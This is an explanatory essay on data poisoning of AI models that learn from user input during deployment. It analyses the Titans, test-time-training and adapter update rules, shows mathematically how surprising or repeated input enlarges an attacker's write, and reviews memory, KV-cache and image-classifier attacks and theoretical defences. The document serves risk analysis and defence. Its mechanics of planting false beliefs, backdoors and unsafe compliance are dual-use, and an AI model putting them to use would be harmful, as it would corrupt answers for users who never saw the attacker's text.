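# Poisoning and manipulation of AI models that write user input into their weights

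## How a deployed model comes to write user input into its weights

A language model predicts what text comes next using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers ordinarily set the weights by training and don't change them after release until the next version. Some newer systems continue training while people use them, so text that a user types, uploads or rates changes the weights that produce later answers. Anyone who supplies input to such a model therefore also supplies training data. In a poisoning attack, an attacker chooses input so that learning from it changes the model's later behaviour in the way the attacker wants.

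Suppose a user types in an ordinary chat that the pharmacy on Mill Road closes at noon on Fridays, when it actually closes at six. The sentence becomes part of the context, the recent text that the model processes along with each new question. If the user later asks in the same chat when to collect a prescription, the model will probably answer "before noon". Once the user closes the chat, the sentence is gone and the weights are unchanged. Praise and correction do not change the weights either. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, explains that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not alter it, because developers make such adjustments in large batches before deployment.

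Some assistants also keep text notes. The application saves a line about the pharmacy and pastes it into later conversations, so the mistake persists after the chat ends. The user can still find the line and delete it, and the underlying model has not changed. A system that writes to its weights instead uses the sentence as a training example and shifts the weights to make those words more probable. A week later, in a new conversation with no note, the model may again answer noon, although one small shift in a large model often changes no visible answer. If the shift does change the answer, there is no line to find and delete, and the model's answers about other pharmacies, or about Fridays, may have changed too.

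### From a sentence to a change in the weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicted the text. The standard loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7. Loss is one measure of *surprise*.

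The *gradient* of the loss gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved a little. A *gradient step* moves each parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, so that the same text would score better next time. Training before release consists of a great many such steps. *Test-time training* means taking them on the input while the model is answering. Almost every system that matters here makes some version of one change, which is what "a write" will mean from now on:

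new parameters = old parameters − step size × gate × gradient of the loss on the input

or, in symbols, W′ = W − η · g(x) · ∇ℓ(W; x), where x is the input. The *write gate* g decides whether and how strongly an input changes the parameters. At zero, the input leaves no trace.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest form, with no gate. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate based on surprise: the service computes the average loss on a user's query, skips the query if the loss is below a threshold, and otherwise gives it a weight that grows exponentially as the loss rises above the threshold. The provider chooses the step size, the loss, the form of the gate and which parameters can change, but the user chooses x, which also affects the gate and the gradient. The formula has no term for who wrote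 x or whether it is true.

Designers also choose which parameters change. The *base weights* are those a model ships with, the same for every user until the provider replaces them. *Fast weights* are parameters that the model changes while it is in use. An *adapter*, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a small set of extra parameters added to a fixed model. A 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix has 16 million entries, but a rank-16 correction to it is the product of two thin matrices with 128,000 entries in total. A service can therefore train, store, swap and delete an adapter with little compute and storage.

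### Four families of design

**Memory modules that change token by token.** *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) connects current networks with quickly changing weights to Schmidhuber's fast-weight programmers of 1992. It finds that all of them store information from earlier tokens in a compact state and use it to process later ones. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines a small network of this kind with attention, which lets a model look back at earlier tokens. Attention takes a lot of computation over long texts, so *Titans* limits it to a window of recent tokens and uses the small network to store information from older ones. Fixed projections turn each token into a key and a value, and the small network takes a gradient step towards producing that value from that key. The gradient measures how surprising the token is. A momentum term carries the surprise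 from one token over to those that follow, and a forgetting gate weakens what the network has already stored. Parameters that encode general knowledge of the task stay fixed throughout.

*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), Google's own account, illustrates surprise with a picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report. The gradient is large, and the memory gives the input priority. *It's All Connected* (2025) presents MIRAS, a framework that generalises the design into a choice of memory structure, learning objective, rule for retaining the past and update algorithm. One MIRAS variant, meant to cope with messy data, penalises large errors more gently so that a single typo in a long document does not cause an outsized write. This variant is also relevant to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can produce odd input at will.

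**Layers that train on the context.** Tandon and colleagues drop the separate memory and continue ordinary language-model training on the text in the model's context. They explain the method with a simplified model that has no attention and so sees only the latest token. When this model predicts the third token of a text, it has no memory of the first. Test-time training has it predict the second token from the first and takes a gradient step on the error, which leaves information about the first token in the weights. The full system, with 3 billion parameters, keeps attention over the last 8,000 tokens or so and takes one gradient step per thousand tokens. It updates only some layers in the last quarter of the network, and each of these is paired with a static layer that stores what the model learned before release. The method was designed for speed, not to remember users, and at a context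 of 128,000 tokens it runs 2.7 times faster than attention over the full text. Once the model's own output fills a batch, the system trains on that too, so a user who steers the output also influences what the model learns from next.

A related method needs no new layers. In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) let one matrix in each of an existing model's feed-forward blocks (the parts that process each position separately) also serve as fast weights. The model answers with the current matrix for a chunk of text, then updates the matrix from that chunk. On a 4-billion-parameter model, this modestly raised the score on a test of long texts at 128,000 tokens, from 74.8 to 77.0 per cent. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions about how the model represents tokens, that if token *v* followed token *k* in earlier text, one update raises the model's score for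 *v* when *k* comes up again and leaves the other scores nearly unchanged. The proof applies whether or not the earlier text is true. In the pharmacy example, roughly, the model's score for "noon" rises after the words that preceded it.

**Adapters that a service updates per query or per user.** The service keeps the base model frozen and writes updates to a LoRA adapter. TLM, a method by Hu and colleagues, adapts a model by training it to better predict its unlabelled test inputs. Feng, Qu and colleagues build on TLM with a service that answers each query using the current adapter, then takes one training step on the text of that query alone, whereas the system of Tandon and colleagues also trains on the model's replies. The adapter starts from zero, carries over between turns, and is deleted when the session ends. Feng, Qu and colleagues also list designs that learn from user feedback during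 a conversation, or that keep an adapter while an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) works through one task. A provider could also keep one adapter per customer for months.

**Some providers often retrain a shared model on user interactions.** This is ordinary fine-tuning on a fast cycle, and it changes the base weights for everyone. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells tools for specialised language models, describes such a loop in its press release, *Datawizz Launches Continuous Learning*. Its product collects prompts, outputs and user feedback and turns them into fine-tuning labels or pairs of better and worse answers. In a customer-support model, an agent's edit to a suggested reply becomes a preference signal, and a reopened ticket counts as a bad outcome. Each release is first checked against real traffic. This is the vendor's own description, with no outside test,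 but it shows how directly a user's action can become a training label.

It is unclear how common the practice will become. Laboratories throw away the data from deployment, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The same source also presents the argument that they need not care, because updating the weights may be unnecessary if a model can hold months of work in its context.

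### How long a write lasts

The same gradient step can be harmless or serious depending on when, if ever, the service undoes it.

| Lifetime of a write | What ends it | Whom a bad write can harm |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The service restores the earlier weights after the answer | The person who asked, if someone else wrote part of the input; outsiders, if the answer helps the asker to hurt them |
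| One session | The service discards the changes when the conversation closes | The same people, through every later answer in that conversation |
| One user's account | The user or the provider deletes the account's adapter | The account holder in all later conversations, and anyone who shares the account |
| The shared model | The provider rolls the model back or retrains it | Every user, including people who never saw the attacker's text |

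Most research systems fall in the top two rows. Feng, Luo and colleagues reset their fast weights between documents to stop one text from leaking into the next. Feng, Qu and colleagues discard the adapter at the end of each session, and they describe earlier safety experiments by Antonelli and colleagues in which the weights return to their starting values after each answer. These resets make the published research less alarming than the general idea sounds. But the reset is separate from the update rule, so a provider who wanted an assistant that improves over months could use any of these rules without it.

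### Who attacks, and for what

The simplest attacker is an ordinary user. In the setting of Feng, Qu and colleagues, this user sends queries, sees the replies, and knows that the service adapts but not how. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) class this as black-box access in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, whereas an attacker with white-box access has the weights or gradients. Poisoning a model used to require more than black-box access. Fine-tuning a model to misbehave required a training interface that accepts examples, while a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safety training) required only the chat window but left the parameters unchanged. When a service trains on user queries, an attacker can submit training examples through the chat window.

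A third party can attack a user without having an account. If the user pastes in a contract, web page or email that the attacker wrote, the system trains on that text as readily as on the user's own words. Using a group of accounts matters mainly for shared models, where one person's contribution is a small part of the training data. A few hundred people, or one person with a few hundred accounts, can push the model in the same direction. In a loop like the one Datawizz describes, customers who reopened tickets to manipulate the model would be supplying training labels.

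Attackers have different aims in changing a model's weights. One is unsafe compliance, where the model comes to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. An ordinary user can pursue this alone in a single session, and the harm falls on the people the answer is used against. Planting a false belief, such as the wrong hours for a pharmacy or a claim about a rival's product, only benefits the attacker if somebody else later asks about it, so it needs a third party's document or a write that reaches other users. The same is true of a *backdoor*, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so ordinary testing tends to miss it. Cruder attackers may just degrade the service by filling the fast weights with junk until answers get worse. Others want to extract information. If users share the changed weights, and those weights hold traces of what other people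 typed, a curious user may be able to draw out the traces with queries.

### What changes when the store is parameters

Prompt injection also hides an attacker's instructions in text that a model will process, and that text can likewise come from an ordinary user or a stranger's web page. Its effect usually depends on the text staying in the context, but text memory can make it last longer. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) give the example of an email that misstates a user's preference and asks for copies of outgoing invoices. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the request as a preference may leak all the later ones. They inserted a single poisoned tool result into 155 sequences of tasks, across five memory systems, and found that none of the five was immune. Because the memory entries are text, they were able to compare the memory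 before and after the poisoned session, pick out the entries that contained the attacker's message, word for word or reworded, and follow those entries into later tasks.

Cached state lies somewhere between text and weights. As a model processes a conversation, it stores the keys and values of attention to avoid recomputing them, and a service may keep this cache after dropping the text that produced it. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) altered images imperceptibly so that a later question, such as which stock to buy, would draw the attacker's answer. With images made by an earlier method, hiding the image from the model before the question cut success to zero. When they optimised the image to survive its own removal, success reached about 90 per cent in the strongest configuration. The attacker needed white-box access, which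 is far more than an ordinary user has. But the influence was stored in cached numbers that people can't read as text. When the researchers swapped caches and left the conversation text unchanged, the attack worked only with the cache from the doctored image, which confirmed that the cache carried the influence. Rebuilding the cache from clean text therefore removes the attack, but it takes some extra time and loses some accuracy on long reasoning tasks.

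Weights hold no readable record of what was written to them, so an auditor who suspects a bad write has to infer it from the model's behaviour, or from input logs if the provider kept them. A saved note affects an answer only when the application retrieves it, whereas changed weights take part in every later answer for as long as the change lasts, including answers on subjects the attacker never mentioned. How far the effect spreads has to be measured by experiment. Feng, Qu and colleagues found that it stayed largely with the request that the attack had prepared. A bad write is also harder to delete, unless the provider can discard the whole adapter. Each gradient depends on the weights that earlier writes left behind, so a bad write influences later ones, and subtracting it does not restore the model to what it would have been without it. The clean remedy is to go back to a copy of the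 weights from before the attack and replay everything that came after, which works only if the provider saved such a copy and knows when the attack began.

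## What the update equations let an attacker control

In the general formula for a write, the user supplies the input x and the provider supplies everything else. How much the user can control through x depends on where x enters the particular update rule. Nearly all the terms in the Titans rule, which Behrouz and colleagues published in full, vary with the input.

### The Titans memory update

Let xₜ be the vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token at position t. Two matrices give its key and value:

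kₜ = xₜ W_K and vₜ = xₜ W_V

The loss of the memory network M is the squared distance between its output and the actual value:

ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ) = ‖Mₜ₋₁(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

The surprise is ∇ℓ, the gradient of this loss with respect to the memory's weights. Two lines then update the memory:

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Sₜ, the step that the memory takes at token t, combines the new gradient, scaled by θₜ, with a share ηₜ of the previous step, which is the momentum. (Here η is the momentum rate, not the step size as in the general formula.) The forgetting gate αₜ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the old memory stays intact, and at 1 the update clears it. To read from the memory, the model computes a query from the current token with a third matrix, W_Q, and runs the memory on that query without updating the memory's weights.

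Before release, training fixes the three matrices and the functions that compute the gates. The input determines the key and the value, and so the error and the gradient. The gate values θₜ, ηₜ and αₜ also depend on the token, so whoever writes the input influences how strongly the memory stores it, how long the surprise affects later updates, and how much older material the memory loses. An input that drove αₜ towards 1 would erase what the user had stored earlier. The equations allow this, but whether any ordinary text can do it depends on how training shaped the gate.

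Attackers choose tokens rather than vectors, which limits them to the keys and values that some text produces. Behrouz and colleagues also scale every key to length 1, so an attacker can't enlarge a write by finding a token with a large key. They mention no such step for values. In one of the three Titans variants, the memory stores the output of attention, which mixes each token with its surroundings, so neighbouring text changes what is stored. In the other two, the memory receives the input directly.

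### A worked example with one number

Suppose the memory is a single number m, which the model multiplies by the key k to predict the target value v. The loss is (m·k − v)², and its gradient with respect to m is 2(m·k − v)k. If the memory starts at 0 and the key is 1, a target of 0.1 gives a gradient of size 0.2, and a target of 10 gives one of size 20. With a step size of 0.1, the first target moves the memory to 0.02 and the second moves it to 2, a hundred times as far.

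If momentum is 0.5 and the tokens that follow produce no gradient of their own, steps of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on come after the step of 2, for a total of 4. Momentum at a constant rate η multiplies a write by 1/(1 − η), so a rate of 0.5 doubles it. The extra steps repeat the surprising input's gradient, so they strengthen the memory of that input, not of the tokens that follow.

Forgetting weakens an attacker's write over time. If the gate removes 1 per cent of the memory at each token, half of the write remains after about 69 tokens and a tenth after about 230, which is less than a page of text.

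The gate values set by training can be far from these round numbers. *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) put a Titans memory into a small model that had to repeat a list of instructions after a long wait, and plotted the gates. In every successful run with momentum, exactly one of the memory's parallel copies kept a momentum rate of about 0.95. In one such run the forgetting gate was about 0.3, so forgetting alone would have left 0.056 per cent of a write after the 21 updates it had to survive. The model still recalled the instructions because momentum keeps adding to the write. With both rates in the Titans equations, a single write grows for about five updates, to 2.5 times its first size, and is still 1.3 times its first size after 21 updates if later input adds nothing. A provider therefore cannot tell from the forgetting rate alone how long a poisoned write will last.

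Waide and Lieck also found that some models that succeeded after a long wait failed after a shorter one, and they suggest that a stored signal needs time to build up. A planted write could likewise have little effect on the next reply and more on a later one. Waide and Lieck think interference from later writes is the most likely limit on how long the memory lasts, and this interference would weaken poison too. They used a toy task, so a language model's gates may behave differently.

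To run quickly on parallel hardware, Titans takes a shortcut that helps the attacker. It divides the text into chunks and measures the error of every token in a chunk against the memory as it stood at the start of the chunk. In the one-number example, separate updates towards a target of 10 would shrink as the memory learned, with the first adding 2 and the second 1.6. Ten copies of the same input inside one chunk would each add 2 and bring the memory to 20.

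Clipping, which caps the size of a gradient, reduces the advantage of extreme input. With a cap of 1, the harmless gradient of 0.2 is unchanged and the attacker's gradient of 20 falls to 1, so the ratio between the two writes drops from 100 to 5. The attacker then needs 20 tokens, whether or not they are in separate chunks, to change the weights as much as one token did without clipping. The cap also weakens writes from surprising input that is true and useful.

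### Weighting queries by perplexity

Services that update an adapter once per query use surprise differently. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, measure it by perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. If s is the average loss on a query and τ a threshold, the weight of the query is

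w = λ · exp(s − τ) if s is above τ, and 0 otherwise.

Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and τ to 3. A query with surprise just above 3 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with surprise 5 gets 0.74. The ratio is e², about 7.4, and does not depend on the threshold. The weight has no upper limit, so a surprise of 10, roughly what random tokens would produce, gives a weight of about 110. The objective they print also multiplies this weight by the perplexity rather than its logarithm, which adds a second factor of 7.4 to the gradient. Feng and colleagues use the logarithm, so only the first factor applies.

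Hu and colleagues favoured surprising queries because, in a preliminary test, training on them helped the model more than training on queries it already predicted well. But selecting and weighting queries by surprise raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on four sets of specialist questions only slightly, by 0.6 to 5.1 per cent over updating on every query equally. The larger benefit was less computing, with 70 per cent fewer training steps when the model adapted while answering. A provider could keep most of that benefit by skipping easy queries and weighting the rest equally.

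The optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes, cancels part of the attacker's advantage. Hu and colleagues use Adam, and Feng and colleagues use a variant called AdamW. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If every gradient becomes 20 times larger, the numerator and denominator both become 20 times larger and the step stays the same. The weight therefore has almost no effect on the size of the step on the first write of a session.

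Later in the session the cancellation is only partial. Suppose ten ordinary queries each produce a gradient of 1 for a parameter, and the eleventh produces 7.4. With Adam's usual settings, the large gradient raises the divisor to about 2.4, so the query contributes about three times as much to the step as an ordinary one would, instead of 7.4 times. After thousands of queries, one large gradient would barely move the divisor, and the attacker would recover nearly the full advantage, spread over the next few steps, so Adam protects short sessions better than long-lived adapters.

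An experiment by Feng and colleagues fits this account. Raising the threshold from 0 to 3 cuts the weight of every admitted query to about a twentieth, but it changed their attack's success by at most 4 percentage points. Titans updates its memory by gradient descent with momentum and no such division, so the attacker gets the full hundredfold difference in the one-number example.

### How a write reaches a later answer

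A large write is useful to an attacker only if it changes the answer that the attacker cares about. A standard approximation from calculus gives an estimate. If φ stands for the adapter's parameters and they change by a small amount Δφ, the log-probability of a given answer y changes by roughly the inner product of Δφ with the gradient of that log-probability. To take an inner product, multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the results. The total change over a session is the sum of the changes from each write, so

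log p(y) after the writes − log p(y) before ≈ Σₜ Δφₜ · ∇log p(y)

Here Δφₜ is the change from write t, and the gradient is taken at the starting parameters. Feng and colleagues use this formula to explain the design of their attack. When a write is a plain gradient step on a text xₜ, its term is the step size times the weight times the inner product of the text's gradient and the answer's gradient. The step size and weight set how far the parameters move, and the inner product shows whether the move favours the answer.

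Suppose a write changes two parameters by (0.3, 0) and the gradient of the answer's log-probability is (2, 1). The inner product is 0.6, so the answer becomes about 1.8 times as likely. A write of (0.1, −0.2) has an inner product of zero, so it leaves the answer's probability almost unchanged. Small contributions of the same sign add up, so eleven writes with an inner product of 0.1 each make the answer about three times as likely.

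In a Titans memory that is a single matrix, the same relation is exact. One write changes what the memory returns for a later query q by 2θ(v − Mk)(k·q), where k is the stored key. Waide and Lieck found the same dependence in practice. Their models recalled an instruction reliably only when something in the later input could be associated with it. A false statement about a pharmacy should therefore affect questions whose queries resemble the stored key, and barely affect questions about football.

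The formula implies that poison should work best when the attacker's text and the target answer push the parameters in the same direction, which usually means that they share a subject. Off-topic text should have little effect, since some of its terms are positive and others negative. Hu and colleagues tested a benign version of this claim on 400 batches of 50 question-and-answer pairs. The inner product between the gradients of the questions and their correct answers was positive or zero in 98.75 per cent of batches. This is why learning from questions alone can improve answers, and an attacker exploits the same link. But averaging over 50 pairs can hide individual pairs with a negative inner product, and the test covered only correct answers. To predict whether a model will comply with a harmful request, one would have to compare the poison's effect on compliance with its effect on refusal,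 since both concern the same subject.

Feng and colleagues found that the topic of the text and its harmful content both mattered. When they trained the adapter on harmless text about the attack's topic, or on harmful text about another topic, most of the effect of updating disappeared. Calculating the inner products requires the weights, so an ordinary user has to guess which text will align with the answer.

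The approximation fails in several situations that attacks tend to produce. It is accurate for small steps, but surprise-based rules take their largest steps on the strangest input. It uses the answer's gradient at the start, although that gradient changes as writes accumulate. It also assumes a fixed conversation, but in a real session the updated model writes different replies, which become part of the context for the final answer.

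Adapters add a less obvious problem. Hu and colleagues start one of an adapter's two thin matrices at zero and the other at random values. At that point, changing the random matrix has no effect, because the model multiplies it by zero. The formula therefore assigns no influence to any change in that matrix, even though such changes matter as soon as the other matrix is no longer zero.

Raising an answer's probability may not change what a user sees. If an answer rises from 1 per cent to 3 per cent while a refusal stands at 90 per cent, a model that always gives its most likely reply will still refuse. The answer will turn up more often, though, if the attacker can sample many replies.

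### What theory proves about poisoned streams

The influence formula traces how a known set of writes affects one answer. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies how an attacker should choose the writes in online learning, where a model updates on examples as they arrive. It analyses linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and answer yes or no according to the sign of the sum. The learner takes one gradient step per example. The attacker knows the whole stream of examples, the algorithm and any defence, and may alter a limited number of examples. The learner forces every example into a bounded range, so the attacker cannot succeed with one enormous outlier.

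Wang and Chaudhuri treat the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker seeks the alterations that do the most damage within these limits. An altered example changes the model and therefore every later update, so they trace its effect through all of those updates, which the influence formula does not do. The effect depends on the example's place in the stream, so an attacker can gain by choosing when to poison as well as what to write. On four datasets, attackers who took the order into account did significantly more damage than those who ignored it.

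Learners whose step size shrank quickly were more vulnerable, probably because later clean examples moved the model too little to undo early poison. The attacks also did more damage when only the final model counted than when every intermediate version did. The final-model setting resembles a provider that trains on a stream of user data and then releases the result, while the other resembles an assistant that answers while it learns. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies defences in the same two settings, again with a linear model.

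*Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) treats the attacker as a controller who steers the model's parameters by changing the data, while honest data move them unpredictably. The attacker need not know the distribution of the honest data in advance. One of the paper's two attack methods plans ahead, and the other uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy by trial. Both came close to the performance of an attacker who knew the distribution, so keeping other users' data secret would be weak protection, at least in that setting.

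*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies when a defence can succeed. The learner fits a sequence of datasets, called tasks, one at a time, with a penalty for moving away from its previous parameters. The defender chooses the penalty. The attacker knows the current model and dataset, and can corrupt some tasks within a budget. Hu and Duan call an attack frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed number. A budget is unbounded if it grows at least as fast as the number of tasks. An attack is shifted if it moves the data in a consistent direction, and unshifted if it only adds noise that averages to zero. A defence succeeds if the model's excess error falls to zero as tasks accumulate.

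| Poisoned tasks | Budget per task | Direction of the poison | Can a defence guarantee success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or unshifted | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or unshifted | Yes |
| Frequent | Bounded | Unshifted | Yes |

The proof for the first row uses a learner that estimates one number, a pharmacy's closing time, from one report per task. The new estimate is c times the old estimate plus (1 − c) times the report, where the defender picks c. The attacker makes every report an hour early, so each step multiplies the gap between the average estimate and the false time by c. If the defender sets c low enough for the model to learn, the estimate ends up an hour wrong, but if c is so close to 1 that the model resists the attack, the model never corrects its own initial error either.

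The second row also covers noise with no direction. Averaging T reports divides the noise variance by T, so if the attacker's noise variance grows as fast as T, the error never vanishes.

The first row shows that clipping bounds each malicious update but doesn't stop an attacker who can keep pushing the model slightly in one direction. However, Hu and Duan prove the negative results by poisoning every task, so their proof doesn't show how much damage poisoning a smaller share would do. In the pharmacy example, a learner that averaged all reports equally would be six minutes off if a tenth of them were an hour early. Rejecting outliers might reduce that error.

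To handle infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan compare two successive updates and discard both if they look abnormal. Their bound on the remaining error grows with the square of the number of poisoned tasks and is inversely proportional to the total number of tasks. With ten times as many poisoned tasks, keeping the same bound takes a hundred times as many tasks overall.

### From linear models to language models

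The distinction between frequent and infrequent attacks also applies to writes that last for different lengths of time. An attacker alone in a session supplies every query, so they fall in the first row of the table even if their text is modest and looks ordinary. A stranger whose document a user pastes in once is closer to the third row. For a shared model, the row depends on whether a group can supply a steady share of the training data.

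The guarantees carry over poorly to language models. Hu and Duan prove them for linear regression in which one set of parameters is correct for every task, and they let the attacker alter only the labels (the answers that the model trains on), not the inputs. A language model that learns by predicting the next token does not separate inputs from labels, since the same text supplies the context and the token to predict. In Titans, too, the key and the value both come from the attacker's token. The guarantee for infrequent attacks also requires informative data in every direction of the parameter space, and the convergence result for frequent, unshifted noise covers only a special stationary case.

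The check for infrequent attacks is also hard to scale because it stores three square matrices with as many rows as the model has parameters. For one rank-16 adapter with 128,000 parameters, each matrix would have more than 16 billion entries, although Hu and Duan propose approximations that need far less storage. They tested the check on image classifiers, including a small nonlinear network trained from scratch, and it caught every poisoned task when they corrupted 10 out of 100. This is encouraging, but the attacks aimed to reduce general accuracy. In a linear model with one correct set of parameters, recovering that set also removes any backdoor, whereas a large network can score well on average and still contain one.

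Hu and Duan defend the linear analysis by arguing that very wide networks behave almost linearly when their parameters stay near their starting values, and that some systems train only a final linear layer. The first argument is reasonable for a few small updates to an adapter, where the influence formula also works best. It is weaker for a Titans memory, because Behrouz and colleagues chose networks of two or more layers to store relations that a linear memory cannot. The theorems also describe what happens as the number of tasks grows without limit, while a chat session may contain a dozen updates. The negative results are more useful here, because a defence that cannot guarantee learning one pharmacy's closing time from steadily poisoned reports cannot provide a general guarantee for a larger model.

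## Experiments on image classifiers that adapt to incoming data

In 2023, two research groups attacked neural networks that classify images and update themselves while in use. These classifiers assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "lorry". A classifier does well on pictures like those it trained on but often fails on others. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) trained one that correctly classified 93 per cent of ordinary pictures but only 19 per cent of pictures with badly degraded contrast. Test-time adaptation is meant to close this gap by updating the model on the incoming pictures, which arrive without correct labels.

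### How a classifier adapts

Many classifiers process pictures in batches and rescale their internal values with batch normalisation. For each internal value z, a layer computes

z′ = γ · (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that value, γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A conventional classifier uses a mean and variance stored from training. An adapting classifier recomputes them from the incoming batch. If every picture in the batch is foggy, subtracting the batch's own mean removes part of the effect of the fog.

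Some methods also take a gradient step. TENT, a widely used one, lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, which is −Σ p log p over the class probabilities p. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 prediction has 0.33, so the step makes the model more confident in the class it already favours, even if that class is wrong. The step changes only γ and β, and these changes carry over to later batches, while the recomputed mean and variance last for one batch.

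Larger batches give steadier statistics. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared batches of 32, 128 and 512 pictures under 12 combinations of corruption and severity, and accuracy with recomputed statistics rose with batch size in all 12. Researchers often use batches of 200, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026). A service therefore has a reason to pool pictures from several customers, which makes each customer's results depend on what the others submit.

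Suppose five customers' pictures produce the internal values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the fourth picture's value is normalized to 0.7, which is above average. If the fifth customer instead submits a picture with a value of 50, the mean rises to 12 and the standard deviation to 19. The fourth picture's value is then normalized to −0.4, which is below average, although nobody altered that picture.

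### Changing the answer to someone else's picture

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, turned this effect into the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA). In each trial they put some malicious pictures into a batch of 200, picked one untouched picture at random and tried to make the classifier give it a particular wrong label. On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, ten malicious pictures succeeded in 93 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods the classifier used. On CIFAR-10-C, which has smaller pictures and ten classes, ten succeeded in about a quarter of trials and 40 in 83 to 93 per cent.

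The same approach can damage everyone's results. With 20 malicious pictures in an ImageNet-C batch, the error rate on the other pictures rose from 48 to 79 per cent. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the attack that tried to preserve the other customers' answers still hit its target in more than 75 per cent of trials. Accuracy on the remaining pictures fell by only about 2 per cent, so a provider that monitored overall accuracy would probably miss the attack.

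In most of these experiments, the malicious pictures exploited only the recomputed statistics. They worked almost as well against methods that also take a gradient step: with ten malicious pictures, the success rate on ImageNet-C was less than 7 percentage points lower. DIA is therefore mainly evidence that an attacker can influence the classifier through a shared calculation that is discarded after each batch, and weaker evidence about lasting changes.

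The attacker in these tests knew the model's current weights and could see every other picture in the batch, as a malicious insider might. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider would struggle to get this information. They also tested defences, including training the base model to resist manipulated pictures and blending the batch's statistics with those stored from training. These defences cut the attack's success on ImageNet-C by roughly 40 to 50 per cent with little loss of accuracy, but an attacker with more manipulated pictures could still succeed.

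### Damage that builds up over a stream

Cong and colleagues gave their attacker much less access. The attacker can submit pictures but can't see the weights or the classifier's answers. The attacker knows which adaptation method the service uses, trains a substitute model on similar pictures, and crafts poison that works on the substitute, hoping it will also work on the real classifier. The aim is to lower overall accuracy.

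DUA, one of the four methods attacked, keeps running averages of the batch-normalisation statistics and updates them after every picture. Ten poisoned pictures cut one DUA classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76 to 42 per cent. The update rule helps explain why so few were enough. With the settings in this experiment, the first picture counts for about a tenth of the new average, and the weight of later pictures shrinks towards 0.5 per cent. The first ten pictures together replace about 55 per cent of the stored statistics.

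Another method, test-time training (TTT), rotates each picture and trains the network to predict the rotation, which changes layers that the classifier also uses. On blurred pictures, the frozen model's accuracy was 62 per cent, while one TTT classifier's accuracy fell to 31 per cent after 50 poisoned pictures and to 27 per cent after 100.

The shape of the loss function also affected how much damage the poison did. After 40 batches of poison, TENT's accuracy on foggy pictures fell by 12.5 percentage points. RPL is a similar method whose loss varies less between ordinary and extreme pictures, and its accuracy fell by 7.7 points. But RPL also gained less from clean pictures, the same trade-off as with clipping.

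Cong and colleagues then varied when the poison arrived:

- **After a clean warm-up.** A TTT classifier gained 8.5 points on blurred pictures by adapting to 5,000 clean ones. The next 100 poisoned pictures cost it 22.6 points.
- **Mixed with clean pictures.** When each of 100 incoming pictures had a 50 per cent chance of being poisoned, a TTT classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 88.5 per cent, against 93.4 per cent with no poison.
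- **Before clean pictures.** A DUA classifier that received 500 poisoned pictures and then 500 clean ones scored 66 per cent on blurred pictures. In the opposite order it scored 44 per cent.

DUA's running average explains the last result. Once each new picture counts for 0.5 per cent of the average, the earlier average keeps only about 8 per cent of its weight after 500 new pictures. Clean pictures can therefore repair the classifier, though its users get worse answers in the meantime. Cong and colleagues found no way to make the damage permanent and left this to future work.

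Poisoned pictures usually had a higher loss than ordinary ones, but so did harmless blurred or foggy pictures. A provider that filtered out high-loss pictures could therefore also remove the harmless ones that the classifier needs to adapt to.

### Limits on what the attacker can see

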